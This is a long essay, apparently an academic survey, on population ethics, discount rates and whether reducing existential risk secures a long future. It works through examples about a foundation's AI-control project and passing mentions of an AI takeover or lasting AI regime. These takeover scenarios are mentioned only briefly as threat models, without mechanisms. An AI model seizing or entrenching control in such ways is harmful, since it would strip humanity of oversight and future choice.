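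The parallel is persuasive about both halves of the asymmetry, but not conclusive. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider Frick's account better than its predecessors but still criticize it. *Against Conditional Beneficence* objects that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons that concern states of the world with reasons that concern the people in them. This objection has some force, since someone could hope, for a child's own sake, that the child comes to exist and flourishes, without thinking of the child as a container for well-being.

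Uncertainty makes the asymmetry harder to apply, because every child has some chance of a miserable life. If a child has a 99% chance of a life at welfare level 80 and a 1% chance of one at −80, and only the misery gives a reason, then having the child looks wrong, and so does having almost any child. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) addresses this with principles that reduce any uncertain choice to choices without uncertainty, and any choice that involves many people to cases with one person. A view about the simple cases then determines a view about the complicated ones, without a separate rule for risk.

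The same worry applies to humanity as a whole. If there are 10¹⁴ future people and one in ten thousand has a miserable life, ten billion people will have miserable lives. If no amount of happiness in other lives can offset theirs, it would be better for humanity to die out. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, calls this position antinatalism. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, denies that the asymmetry supports antinatalism.

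Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, shows one way to avoid it, which is to treat suffering and happiness as different kinds of reasons. The suffering in a possible life can require us not to create that life, while the happiness in it can only permit us to create it despite the suffering. On this view, parents may have a child who will probably be happy, and humanity may continue, but neither is required. This fits ordinary attitudes to having children well, but it fits less well with how many people see extinction. They think the end of humanity would be a tragedy, rather than one of two acceptable options.

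### What the impossibility theorems establish

Anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion has to give up at least one assumption of the mere-addition argument: that adding worthwhile lives which harm nobody doesn't make things worse, that a larger total of well-being shared equally among the same number of people is better, or that "better than" ranks outcomes consistently and completely. This is a small impossibility theorem, and the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of stronger ones.

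Arrhenius's theorems matter because many people are willing to reject the assumption about adding lives, and several of the theorems replace it with a ban on the Sadistic Conclusion, which is much harder to give up. No possible ranking of outcomes can meet all the conditions in any one of these theorems. Holding that morality is about more than good outcomes doesn't avoid the problem either, because, as Greaves reports, Arrhenius proved parallel results with "ought to be chosen over" in place of "is better than".

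A theory called geometrism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and never counts an extra happy life as a loss, but it can favor inequality. It counts the happiest person's well-being in full, the next happiest person's slightly less, and so on, so the value of any number of barely worthwhile lives stays below a ceiling. Suppose Jim's well-being is 100 and Bob's is 20. Moving 40 units from Jim to Bob, so that both are at 60, makes the world worse on this theory because Jim's well-being had the greater weight. Ted Sider, who devised geometrism, offered it only as an illustration and did not believe it.

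Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, write that the theorems seem to show that our considered moral beliefs are inconsistent, so at least one of them is false. The theorems don't show which. Every theorem Greaves surveys includes a condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion or something close to it, and the total view satisfies all the other conditions. Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion is therefore a simple way to avoid all of these contradictions. Others would rather accept that some outcomes can't be compared, or that the ranking of two options can depend on what else is available.

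In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and demographers agree that an ethical theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They also agree that the conclusion's links to many plausible principles are no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that other properties of a theory matter and may be decisive. They don't endorse the conclusion or the total view.

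The signatories had different reasons for taking this position. Some distrust the intuition because nobody can picture 10¹⁵ people, because we tend to imagine ourselves living in one of the two worlds and prefer the happy one, or because we may mistake a life barely worth living for a bad life. Others doubt that "barely worth living" has a clear enough meaning, or point out that populations of that size may never be an option. A person-affecting theorist can also sign on the grounds that nobody in the crowded world has a complaint, provided that the two worlds contain different people and that a barely worthwhile life is the best each person in the crowded world could have.

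The signatories also cite a late remark by Parfit, who had come to think it was a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seem implausible. Critics discussing Spears (2021), which announced the statement, complained that it offered a list of eminent names in place of an argument. The complaint has some merit, since most of the arguments were already in print. Still, the statement is good evidence that specialists no longer treat the Repugnant Conclusion as a refutation of the total view, and that the view remains a serious contender, though it is no evidence that the view is true.

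### Preventing bad lives

Even people who reject the total view have reason to fear the lasting AI regime that Greaves and MacAskill describe. Suppose 10¹⁴ people would live in misery under it, and the control project lowers the chance of such a regime by one in a hundred million. The project then prevents a million miserable lives in expectation. Under the asymmetry, preventing those lives counts in full, even if creating a happy future of the same size would count for nothing.

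The asymmetry alone gives no reason to prevent a regime whose subjects would have dull, unfree lives that were still just worth living. The subjects also could not complain that the regime had made them worse off, since a freer world would have contained different people. A person-affecting view can condemn such a regime for its subjects' sake only if it has an answer to this non-identity problem. Pummer's view has one, because it can require us to make future lives better rather than worse. Presentism has no answer, and it also ignores future misery, because it counts only the interests of people alive now. Those are the interests that Bostrom's 2026 model of when to build superintelligence takes into account.

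Extinction would prevent miserable lives too, so someone who accepts the asymmetry and expects a lot of misery in the future may have much less reason to work on the risks from asteroids than on those from superintelligence.

### Acting without knowing which view is right

Given the impossibility theorems, it would be strange to be certain of any of these views. Greaves and Ord ask what a person should do while uncertain. They prefer to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, which means estimating how much better or worse an option is under each theory, multiplying by your confidence in that theory, and adding up the results. An alternative is to act on whichever theory seems likeliest, but if that theory has a probability of only 10%, you might choose something that you are 90% sure is much worse.

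Suppose seven billion people could each give up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being to lower the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. Together they would lose the equivalent of seven million lives. If humanity would otherwise last another million years on average, with seven billion people per century, 7 × 10¹³ future lives are at stake, and the sacrifice saves 700 million of them in expectation. The net gain is 693 million lives on the total view, while on a person-affecting view the result is a loss of seven million, 1/99 the size of that gain. So the sacrifice is worth making if your confidence in the total view is more than about 1% of your confidence in the person-affecting view.

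The same calculation applies to the foundation with $1 million. Bednets would save about 250 people now alive. The control project would save about 80, plus a million future people in expectation if 10¹⁴ people are still to come. The control project then has the higher expected value for a director who thinks there is even a 1-in-5,000 chance that future lives count in full. Greaves and Ord call this overpowering. The total view determines the choice, even for someone who thinks it is almost certainly false, because so much is at stake if it is true.

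The method needs a common scale for different theories, and it isn't obvious that there is one. Compare four people at welfare level 50 with sixteen people at level 25. The average view favors the small group by 25 units, and the total view favors the large group by 200. With equal confidence in each view, the method favors the large group. But the average view doesn't specify the size of its units, and if we multiply them by a million, the method favors the small group. Greaves and Ord have a natural way to set the scale when comparing the total view with a person-affecting view. Both theories agree about the value of helping someone who already exists, so we can make that value equal and scale the other values to match. They consider it an open question whether the total view would win in realistic cases under methods that try to give each theory equal influence.

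Overpowering also depends on which theories a person takes seriously. Greaves and Ord leave out theories on which some outcomes can't be compared, which many person-affecting philosophers hold. Among the theories they do consider, the only partial exception they know of is the critical-level views, whose stakes grow with the population as the total view's do. A simple asymmetry view, on which misery in extra lives counts and happiness doesn't, would be another exception. If 5% of future people would live at −80 and the rest at 80, the average future life is worth 72 on the total view and −4 on the asymmetry view. Someone unsure which of the two is right would need more than about 5% confidence in the total view to favor survival, however many future people there would be.

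The deepest objection is that the reasoning proves too much. A mugger with no weapon might promise you any amount of happiness, by magic, in return for your wallet. If you multiply a tiny chance that he is honest by a large enough promise, you should hand it over. The method also comes close to bringing back the Repugnant Conclusion, since for someone with the slightest confidence in the total view a sufficiently large population of barely worthwhile lives can come out ahead of any happy one. (Strictly, if they also have some confidence in critical-level views, the lives must be a little better than that.)

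Greaves and Ord take this seriously, but they think the extinction case is more like insuring a house than paying the mugger. The total view has many able defenders, and we should probably give it at least a 1% chance of being right, far more than we should give the mugger's claim. They don't think it unreasonable for a reader who finds overpowering unacceptable to reject expected value as a guide to moral uncertainty while still using it for ordinary risks. But that reader would need another method, and Greaves and Ord know of few plausible ones that have been worked out.

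## Whether benefits count for less the later they come

The figure of 10¹⁴ future lives gives equal weight to a person born 500,000 years from now and a person born this year. Governments normally give later benefits less weight. When a finance ministry compares a flood barrier with a hospital, it applies a discount rate, the annual rate at which future benefits lose weight. At 3% a year, $1,000 of benefits a century from now counts as about $52 today.

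There are four reasons to discount future benefits, and they apply to different things. Pure time preference means giving less weight to well-being only because it comes later. Growing wealth is a reason to discount money, since an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Uncertainty is a reason to discount any effect that may fade or never happen. The chance of extinction is a reason to discount all later benefits, because nobody might be alive to receive them.

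### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually combine pure time preference and growing wealth in a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician who studied how much a society should save:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on consumption, meaning the goods and services that people use. A project that takes a little consumption from people now and gives more to people later does good overall only if its annual return is higher than r. The rate of pure time preference is δ, the annual growth of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. A dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

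The formula was at the center of a dispute about climate change. In a 2007 review, the economist Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. The economist William Nordhaus used a much higher rate. *Discounting for climate change* (Greaves) lists his 2008 settings as 1% for δ, 2 for η and 2% for g, which gives 5%, while *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts his long-term rate at 4.5%. A million dollars of damage in a hundred years counts as about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and $7,600 at 5%. Stern concluded that the world should act widely and at once, and Nordhaus that it should start slowly and do more later. Nearly all of this disagreement came from the discount rate.

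With the parameter values Greaves lists, pure time preference accounts for only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between the two discount rates, and ηg accounts for the rest. Stern accepted the ethical arguments for a zero rate of pure time preference. His 0.1% represents the annual chance that something other than climate change wipes out humanity.

The two economists also disagreed about method. Nordhaus thought the discount rate should come from the returns people earn on investments, and he cited figures of around 6%. He accused Stern of taking "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner". Nordhaus had a point, because if another investment would do more for future people at the same cost, we should choose that one. But this is a reason to choose carefully among ways of helping future people, not to help them less. Market returns also reflect the choices of people alive now,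 since unborn people can't buy or sell anything.

ηg applies to money and not to lives, which is what matters most for longtermism. A rich person gains less than a poor one from an extra $100, but doesn't lose less by dying. For this reason the British Treasury has discounted health at 1.5% a year, well below its general rate of 3.5%. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) advise the Treasury to use the same rate for health as for everything else. But they would also let the money value of health rise over time, and if it rises by 2% a year, the results hardly change.

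### What pure time preference does to lives

Unlike discounting for growing wealth, pure time preference applies to lives. At 3% a year, saving one life now is worth as much as saving 19 lives a century from now, or more than 2.6 million lives 500 years from now. A lower rate has the same effect but takes longer. At 1%, a constant benefit that lasts forever is worth only as much as 100 undiscounted years of it. Even if humanity settled the stars and a trillion trillion people were alive 5,000 years from now, at that rate they would count for less than 250 people today.

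Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to discount benefits merely because they come later, and the philosopher Henry Sidgwick had taken a similar view before him. The idea is that curing a headache does the same good in any year if the person and the pain are the same.

The economist Tyler Cowen added an argument that doesn't simply assume impartiality. Suppose that Sarah could live in this century with a well-being of 80 or in the next with a well-being of 85, and that her choice affects nobody else. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a well-being of 85 in a century's time counts as only 31, so a planner who discounts would choose the earlier life, even though the later one is better for Sarah and no worse for anyone else.

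Discounting also has strange implications for the past. If the 3% rate runs backward as well as forward, a death in 1526 was 2.6 million times as bad as a death today. A planner could avoid this by discounting only the future, but might then choose to save one person in 2126 rather than ten in 2226. Someone in 2226 who weighs the past and present equally will think this was a mistake, and the planner could have predicted that. Greaves considers this less serious than making a plan you know you will later try to reverse.

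### The case for favoring the present

The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that a zero rate would place too great a burden on people alive now. He calculated that, under some plausible-looking assumptions, they would have to save over two-thirds of their income. Such figures follow from a simple model in which all income comes from capital and capital always earns the same return. The best share of income to save is then g divided by that return, which by the Ramsey rule equals 1/η when δ is zero. With η at 1.25, every generation should save 80% of its income for people who will be richer than it is.

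This conclusion is hard to accept, but pure time preference does little to avoid it. If capital earns 5%, raising δ to 1% lowers the share of income saved only from 80% to 64%. Leaving δ at zero and raising η to 3 lowers it to 33%. Some economists have therefore concluded that η must be higher than Arrow supposed, and others that technical progress will make future people rich without so much saving. The objection also concerns transferring money to richer people, whereas preventing extinction determines whether there are any later people.

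A zero rate can also make a planner oddly indifferent to delay. In the technical annexes to their review, Freeman and Groom consider an economy with no growth or risk. At a zero rate, a hospital now would be as good as the same hospital in 1,000 years. At 0.5%, one hospital now would be worth about two in 140 years. They think most officials would obviously choose the hospital now in both cases, so a small positive rate only partly solves the problem.

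Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond raised a more technical difficulty in the 1960s. If the future never ends, the total well-being in it can be infinite. A future in which everyone is at level 2 forever then has the same total as one in which everyone is at level 1 forever, although it is clearly better. Koopmans showed that δ must be positive if a ranking of endless futures is to meet some attractive conditions, including that small changes in well-being never cause sudden jumps in the ranking. One reply is to drop the condition about sudden jumps, and another is that humanity will not last forever. The most practical reply, from the economist Partha Dasgupta, is that any positive rate will do, however small. At Greaves's example rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year, an endless stream of benefits is worth as much as 10¹⁰² years of the same benefits without discounting, which is more than enough for the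 longtermist argument.

Some economists argue instead that if citizens discount the future, an elected government should too. People's impatience about their own lives may affect how soon they want someone to launch superintelligence, but it doesn't show how they would weigh other people's lives. Experiments on short-term private choices often find discount rates of around 30% a year, at which a death in ten years would count one-fourteenth as much as a death today. Studies that ask people to choose on behalf of society usually find much lower rates, often close to 1% or below, though Freeman and Groom also cite a recent study that found about 4%. The economist Arthur Pigou thought a government was a trustee for unborn generations as well as its present citizens. On that view, even a unanimous preference among living voters would not settle the matter.

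The last argument is that we owe more to people close to us. Most people think a parent may put their own child before a stranger, and Arrow thought a generation could likewise favor itself. Cowen and Parfit replied that the value of a benefit and the duty to provide it are separate questions. A parent who favors their own child need not think that the stranger's child matters less. This kind of partiality could therefore limit the deontic form of strong longtermism without affecting the axiological form. It also doesn't support a constant annual discount rate, because people born in 2500 and people born in 2600 are equally strangers to us, yet at 1% a year the earlier group counts 2.7 times as much.

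### What experts recommend

Drupp and colleagues asked 627 economists who had published on discounting about public projects with effects more than 100 years away, and 185 gave figures. The overall discount rates they recommended ranged from 0 to 10%, with a median of 2%, and more than three-quarters found 2% acceptable. They agreed less about pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, and 38% chose a rate between 0 and 0.1%, but the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%.

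Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, put the same questions to philosophers who had written on the subject. Their median for pure time preference was zero, and 64% of those who answered chose zero, compared with 25% of the economists. The sample of philosophers was small, as only 29 replied and only 15 gave any figures. In a 2026 survey for the British review, the median was 0.5% among all respondents and 0.1% among a subgroup of experts.

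The surveys probably overstate how many experts favor the present for its own sake. Nesje and colleagues found that the risk of extinction was the most common reason, in both professions, for choosing a rate above zero. Like Stern, many of these experts were therefore using δ to represent the chance that nobody will be alive.

### Uncertainty about the future

Uncertainty about the right discount rate can justify using a lower rate for more distant benefits, as the economist Martin Weitzman showed. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year. A benefit a century from now then has either 0.37 or 0.008 times the weight of the same benefit today. The average is 0.19, the same as if we discounted at 1.7% throughout. Over 500 years, the equivalent rate is only 1.1%, because almost all of the average comes from the lower rate. Another economist, Christian Gollier, got the opposite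 result by averaging future values instead of present ones. Greaves reports wide agreement that something like Weitzman's conclusion is right, though economists still disagree about why.

Uncertainty about growth also lowers the discount rate. If future people might be much poorer than we are, an extra dollar could do them a lot of good, which is a reason to save more. Freeman and Groom subtract half a percentage point from their rate to allow for rare disasters.

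The British government moved in this direction in 2026, when it lowered its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3%, according to the University of York (2026). Freeman and Groom recommend 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% for the next 45 and 2.25% for the 50 after that, which gives a benefit in 125 years about 1/22 of its full weight. For projects that protect society from disasters, such as preparing for pandemics, they recommend lower rates that would leave a benefit in 125 years with more than a quarter of its weight. Beyond 125 years they recommend no rate and would have officials analyze the effects on welfare directly. Nearly all of the future that longtermists care about lies in that period. Tarsney, in *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change?*, similarly argues that over long periods a discount rate is at best a poor proxy for the moral considerations behind it.

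### The chance that nobody will be there

If humanity has the same small chance of extinction every year, its chance of surviving to a given date shrinks the same way a discounted benefit does. An annual risk h gives a probability of e^(−ht) that people still exist after t years, so the expected value of benefits to them falls at the rate h. Stern's rate of 0.1% a year implies a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century, while 0.7% implies about 50% and 1% implies 63%.

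Discounting for extinction risk uses the same arithmetic as pure time preference, but its meaning is different. Someone who discounts for extinction can think that a life in the year 3000 would matter as much as a life today, and still doubt that anyone will be there to live it. People can also change the risk of extinction, whereas nothing we do could lower pure time preference. Halving a permanent risk of 0.1% a year, for example, would double humanity's expected future from 1,000 years to 2,000. Estimates such as Greaves and MacAskill's 10²⁴ are expected numbers that already allow for the chance of extinction, so discounting them for that risk would count it twice.

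Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, ask what happens when people raise their estimate of the risk of extinction. In each period of their model, each person has a constant chance m of dying and humanity has a constant chance M of going extinct. Nobody has any other reason to discount the future. A selfish person multiplies the value of consumption by (1 − M)(1 − m) for each period of delay. It makes no difference to this person whether they die alone or with everyone else.

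Someone who cares equally about their descendants also takes account of the birth rate, b, so the multiplier becomes (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b). In a constant population, births exactly replace deaths, so (1 − m)(1 + b) is 1, leaving 1 − M. Having children therefore makes up for a person's own death but not for extinction. Suppose m is 1% a year and people raise their estimate of M from 0.1% to 1%. The selfish person's discount rate rises from about 1.1% to 2%, while the altruist's rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.

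Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging a higher risk makes people less patient, and so less willing to pay for later benefits, including the prevention of extinction. They allow one exception. People who believe that a particular measure will work, such as pausing the development of dangerous AI, can support it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time.

This exception is larger than it sounds, because M is fixed in the model, which contains no program that could reduce it. If the danger were confined to the coming year and a program would remove it, the program would be worth ten times as much at a 10% chance of extinction as at a 1% chance. A greater danger would therefore give people more reason to act. Christiano's warning about a takeover within a few years is closer to this case than to one of permanent danger, which the paradox fits better. Halving a permanent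 risk of 0.1% a year adds 1,000 years to humanity's expected future, but halving a risk of 1% a year adds only 100. Thorstad models this kind of result in detail. Growiec and Prettner also offer no evidence about behavior, so whether people who expect extinction become less patient remains an open question.

### Which kinds of discounting would defeat longtermism

Growing wealth doesn't affect the argument from future lives, but it does weaken Greaves and MacAskill's fallback option of investing the money and waiting. With growth of 2% a year, people in 200 years will be 52 times as rich as we are, and if η is 2, an extra dollar will do about 1/2,750 as much good for them. The investment would have to earn more than 4% a year to make waiting worthwhile.

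Uncertainty about an effect reduces its expected value, sometimes greatly. But the reduction keeps growing with time only if the effect keeps fading, and longtermists look for effects that don't fade.

Pure time preference is the main threat to the longtermist argument. Suppose that the foundation's control project would lower the probability of an immediate catastrophe by one in a hundred million, and that humanity would otherwise last a million years with 100 million births a year, giving the same 10¹⁴ future people as before. The table shows how many lives the project would save in expectation, after discounting.

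| Rate of pure time preference | Future lives saved, after discounting | Share of these more than a century away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 61% |
| 1% | 100 | 37% |
| 3% | 33 | 5% |

The control project also saves 80 people alive now, and bednets would save 250. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the project is more than four times as good as bednets, and most of its value lies in the far future. At 0.5%, it wins by 280 to 250, but fewer than half of the 280 lives are more than a century away, so strong longtermism no longer explains the choice. At 1%, it loses by 180 to 250. The rate that the median economist recommends would hardly affect a decision about a bridge, but it is enough to defeat strong longtermism in this example.

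An extinction risk of 0.5% or 1% a year would reduce the figure of a million by as much, but only if the risk were permanent. A 50% chance of extinction this decade, followed by safety, would only halve it.

Uncertainty about ethics strengthens the case for longtermism here, as it did with population ethics. Suppose the foundation's director is almost sure that the right rate of pure time preference is 1%, but thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that it is zero. Under Greaves and Ord's method of weighting each view by its probability, that small chance adds 100 lives to the control project's total, bringing it to 280, compared with 250 for bednets. Anyone who argues against longtermism from pure time preference must therefore be more certain of it than the director is, or reject the method.

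## Whether lowering the risk of extinction secures a long future

A donor who counts future people in full and rejects pure time preference can still doubt that the control project would save a million lives. That figure depends on the assumption that 10¹⁴ people will be born if humanity avoids a catastrophe now. That many will be born only if humanity also survives the next century and the ones after it.

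David Thorstad turns this doubt into a challenge to longtermism in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He accepts the total view and the use of expected value, so longtermists can't answer him by defending either. Many longtermists believe that existential risk is very high this century and that reducing it has astronomical value. Toby Ord, for example, put the risk by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad uses 20% and argues that higher risk makes the claim of astronomical value harder to defend.

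### The simple model

Let v be the value of one century of human life, and let r be the chance of extinction in each century, which never changes. Humanity gets the value of this century with probability 1 − r, the value of the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only 4v, or four centuries like this one, while at 0.1% it is worth 999v.

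Now suppose we can cut this century's risk by a fraction f but can't affect later risks. This raises our chance of surviving the century by fr. Surviving is worth v/r, because we get this century's v plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r. The cut is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. When risk is high, a 10% cut is more likely to make the difference between survival and extinction, but the future we can expect if we survive is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. A 10% cut is worth a tenth of a century's value whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%, and even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century's value.

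The pessimist's case is weaker if we compare equal absolute cuts in risk instead of equal percentage cuts. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05v if it starts at 20% and 0.5v if it starts at 2%. Comparing percentage cuts may seem unfair, since halving a risk of 20% is probably harder than halving a risk of 2%.

If a century contains ten billion lives and the risk stays at 20%, the foundation's control project saves 500 lives in expectation instead of a million. That is still twice as many as bednets would save, so the model doesn't show that the project wastes money. Thorstad allows that work on existential risk may be quite valuable at current levels of spending. But the estimates behind the comparison could easily be wrong by more than a factor of two.

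### Why growth doesn't rescue the pessimist

Later centuries might be worth more than this one, because more people could live in them and have better lives. Thorstad models the value of the Nth century as N times v (linear growth) or N² times v (quadratic growth), which makes the same cut worth fv/r or fv(2 − r)/r², respectively. He also considers cubic growth, which might occur if humanity settled space at a steady speed in every direction. The table shows what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth.

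| Growth in value | Risk of 20% a century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth makes the cut more valuable at every level of risk, but the increase is far larger when risk is low. With quadratic growth, the cut is worth about 11,000 times as much at a risk of 0.2% a century as at 20%. Most of the value lies in distant centuries, and at 20% a century humanity has only an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries. A longtermist who convinces people that risk is high may therefore weaken the case for reducing it.

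Longer-lasting reductions don't help much either. If a new institution cut the risk by 10% in every century from now on, the reduction would be worth 0.56v at a starting risk of 20%. A 90% cut in every century would be worth 45v, but the institution or its successors would have to keep working for as long as humanity exists.

### The time of perils

The pessimist's best answer is the time of perils hypothesis, the idea that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularized the idea, imagined that many civilizations discover technologies powerful enough to destroy them, and that some learn to limit their use in time.

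Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.01% in every century after that. If humanity survives the first two centuries, the future after them is worth 9,999v. The chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. A 10% cut in this century's risk lowers it to 18% and raises that chance to 65.6%. The increase of 1.6 percentage points is worth about 160v, or 1,600 times what the same cut is worth in the simple model.

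In general, if the dangerous period lasts N centuries and S is the value of the safe future, the cut is worth:

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S

The first term can never exceed v, so any astronomical value has to come from the second. That term shrinks quickly as the dangerous period gets longer, and S is large only if the later risk is very low. With a risk of 20% during the dangerous period, a 10% cut is worth:

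| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, they should spend a lot on protection. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

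If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% a century, the control project saves about 800,000 lives. This is close to the original million because, at that later risk, humanity survives about a million more years on average, the same span that Greaves and MacAskill used to reach 10¹⁴. Their estimate therefore already assumes something like the end of the time of perils.

### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

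Pessimists usually think the risk is high because new technology has given people new ways to destroy themselves. Future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise. A pessimist needs some reason to expect it to fall instead, and Thorstad finds three common reasons too weak.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, for example by becoming more united. But a world government would have only twenty times as many people to protect as a country with a twentieth of the world's population, while the fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% is a factor of 2,000.

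The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner bases his argument on growing wealth instead. In his economic model, consumption raises the risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people get richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so a society that divides its resources well spends more and more on safety. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he points out that the main risks people fear, AI and engineered pandemics, come from technology rather than consumption. Safety research can also create danger, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect them toward it. And countries tend to underspend on safety because most of the benefit goes to others.

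Another hope is that humanity will spread to other planets. This would protect it from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in 10,000 this century. A superintelligence that had taken control of the Earth would probably not leave a Mars colony alone. Settlements around distant stars would have years to prepare for trouble elsewhere, but they probably won't exist for millennia. With a 20% risk of extinction each century, humanity has about a 1% chance of lasting another 2,000 years.

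Thorstad sets aside the argument from AI, which he considers too complicated for a single paper. This leaves a large gap, because AI is the most plausible way for risk to fall quickly and permanently. An aligned superintelligence might detect every attempt to build a biological weapon, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival.

A forum essay, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, adds that asteroids and nuclear war remain threats for as long as we are exposed to them, whereas the arrival of superintelligence may be a transition that humanity goes through only once. The risk from superintelligence therefore need not recur in later centuries. Superintelligence may also be impossible, in which case we never face the danger. A constant value of r is therefore a poor model of such a risk.

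But the essay concedes that some risk could persist after the transition unless a benign superintelligence gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors. If several powerful systems shared the world, they might invent new weapons or go to war, and each new generation of systems would bring another chance of losing control. AI supports the time of perils hypothesis best if one actor becomes strong enough to police everyone else indefinitely, which many people would consider dangerous in itself.

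The appeal to AI also changes who should find longtermism convincing. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible has less reason to fear a catastrophe this century and less reason to expect the risk to fall. They might still care about pandemics or nuclear war, but they can't appeal to AI as a reason to think that surviving these would secure a long future.

### Three mistakes in the published estimates

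Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the same reasoning to well-known calculations.

The first mistake is to treat the total risk over all of history as something people today can reduce. Bostrom calculated that if the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives over a billion years, lowering existential risk by one in a hundred million would save 100 million lives. His result holds only if the reduction applies to the total risk over those billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to average less than about two in a million per century. No generation can guarantee that its successors will be so careful. One generation that runs a one-in-ten risk adds about as much to the total as 100,000 generations that each run a one-in-a-million risk.

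The second mistake is to estimate the value of reducing one danger while ignoring the others. Thorstad's example is the $250 billion pandemic program that Greaves and MacAskill also used. Under the most favorable published estimate of biological risk, the program costs about 13 cents for each year of life saved, assuming that humanity otherwise lasts a million years. If total existential risk is 20% a century and the program lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to at least $250, compared with about $100 for the best global health programs. If total risk is 1% a century, the cost is $50 or less, so the pandemic program is again cheaper. Under the two less favorable estimates of biological risk, it is more expensive than the best global health programs at either level of total risk.

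The third mistake is to assume that the population will grow to fill whatever space it has. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in many rich countries the figure is well below two. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected what would happen if the world average settled at 1.66 children per woman. The population would shrink, and only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. In that case the control project would save at most 300 future lives, even if humanity faced no further risk of extinction.

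This projection extends a few decades of low fertility over many centuries, so it can't rule out a much larger population. Groups that have many children might eventually outnumber the rest, although Thorstad notes that their birth rates are falling too. Digital minds are a more serious exception, because their designers could make them want to reproduce. Still, the projection is a fair answer to estimates that simply multiply the number of people a planet could support by the number of years it will stay habitable.

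Even if space settlement is rapid, the result depends on how fast the population can grow. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modeled a civilization that starts spreading within 1,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light. In his example, spending on survival beats spending on global health if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3% a century. When Thorstad assumed that each colony needs 1,000 years to fill up before it sends out settlers, the threshold fell to about 0.15% a century.

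### How much a small chance of safety is worth

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replies in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that all these corrections assume a particular model of the future, and a donor may not be sure which model is right. Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable and, if it is, a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after escaping one particular catastrophe. Preventing that catastrophe is then worth about 100 times less than if safety were certain to follow, which matters little if the original figure was astronomical.

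He also argues that a short future could contain an enormous number of lives if it included digital minds. Thorstad's figures support this to some extent. At a risk of 20% a century, Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for the Solar System falls from 10²⁷ lives to 4 × 10¹⁹, which is still a vast number. But the smaller figure assumes that the Solar System is full from the start, and at that level of risk humanity would probably have only a few centuries to settle it.

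The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued more generally that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, so Thorstad must do more than show that the arguments for the time of perils are inconclusive. Chappell is right about the arithmetic. Someone who gives a 1% probability to the example worth 160v, and otherwise accepts the simple model, should value the 10% cut at about 1.7v rather than 0.1v. The control project would then save about 8,500 lives. A probability of one in 1,600 is enough to double the value of the cut from 0.1v.

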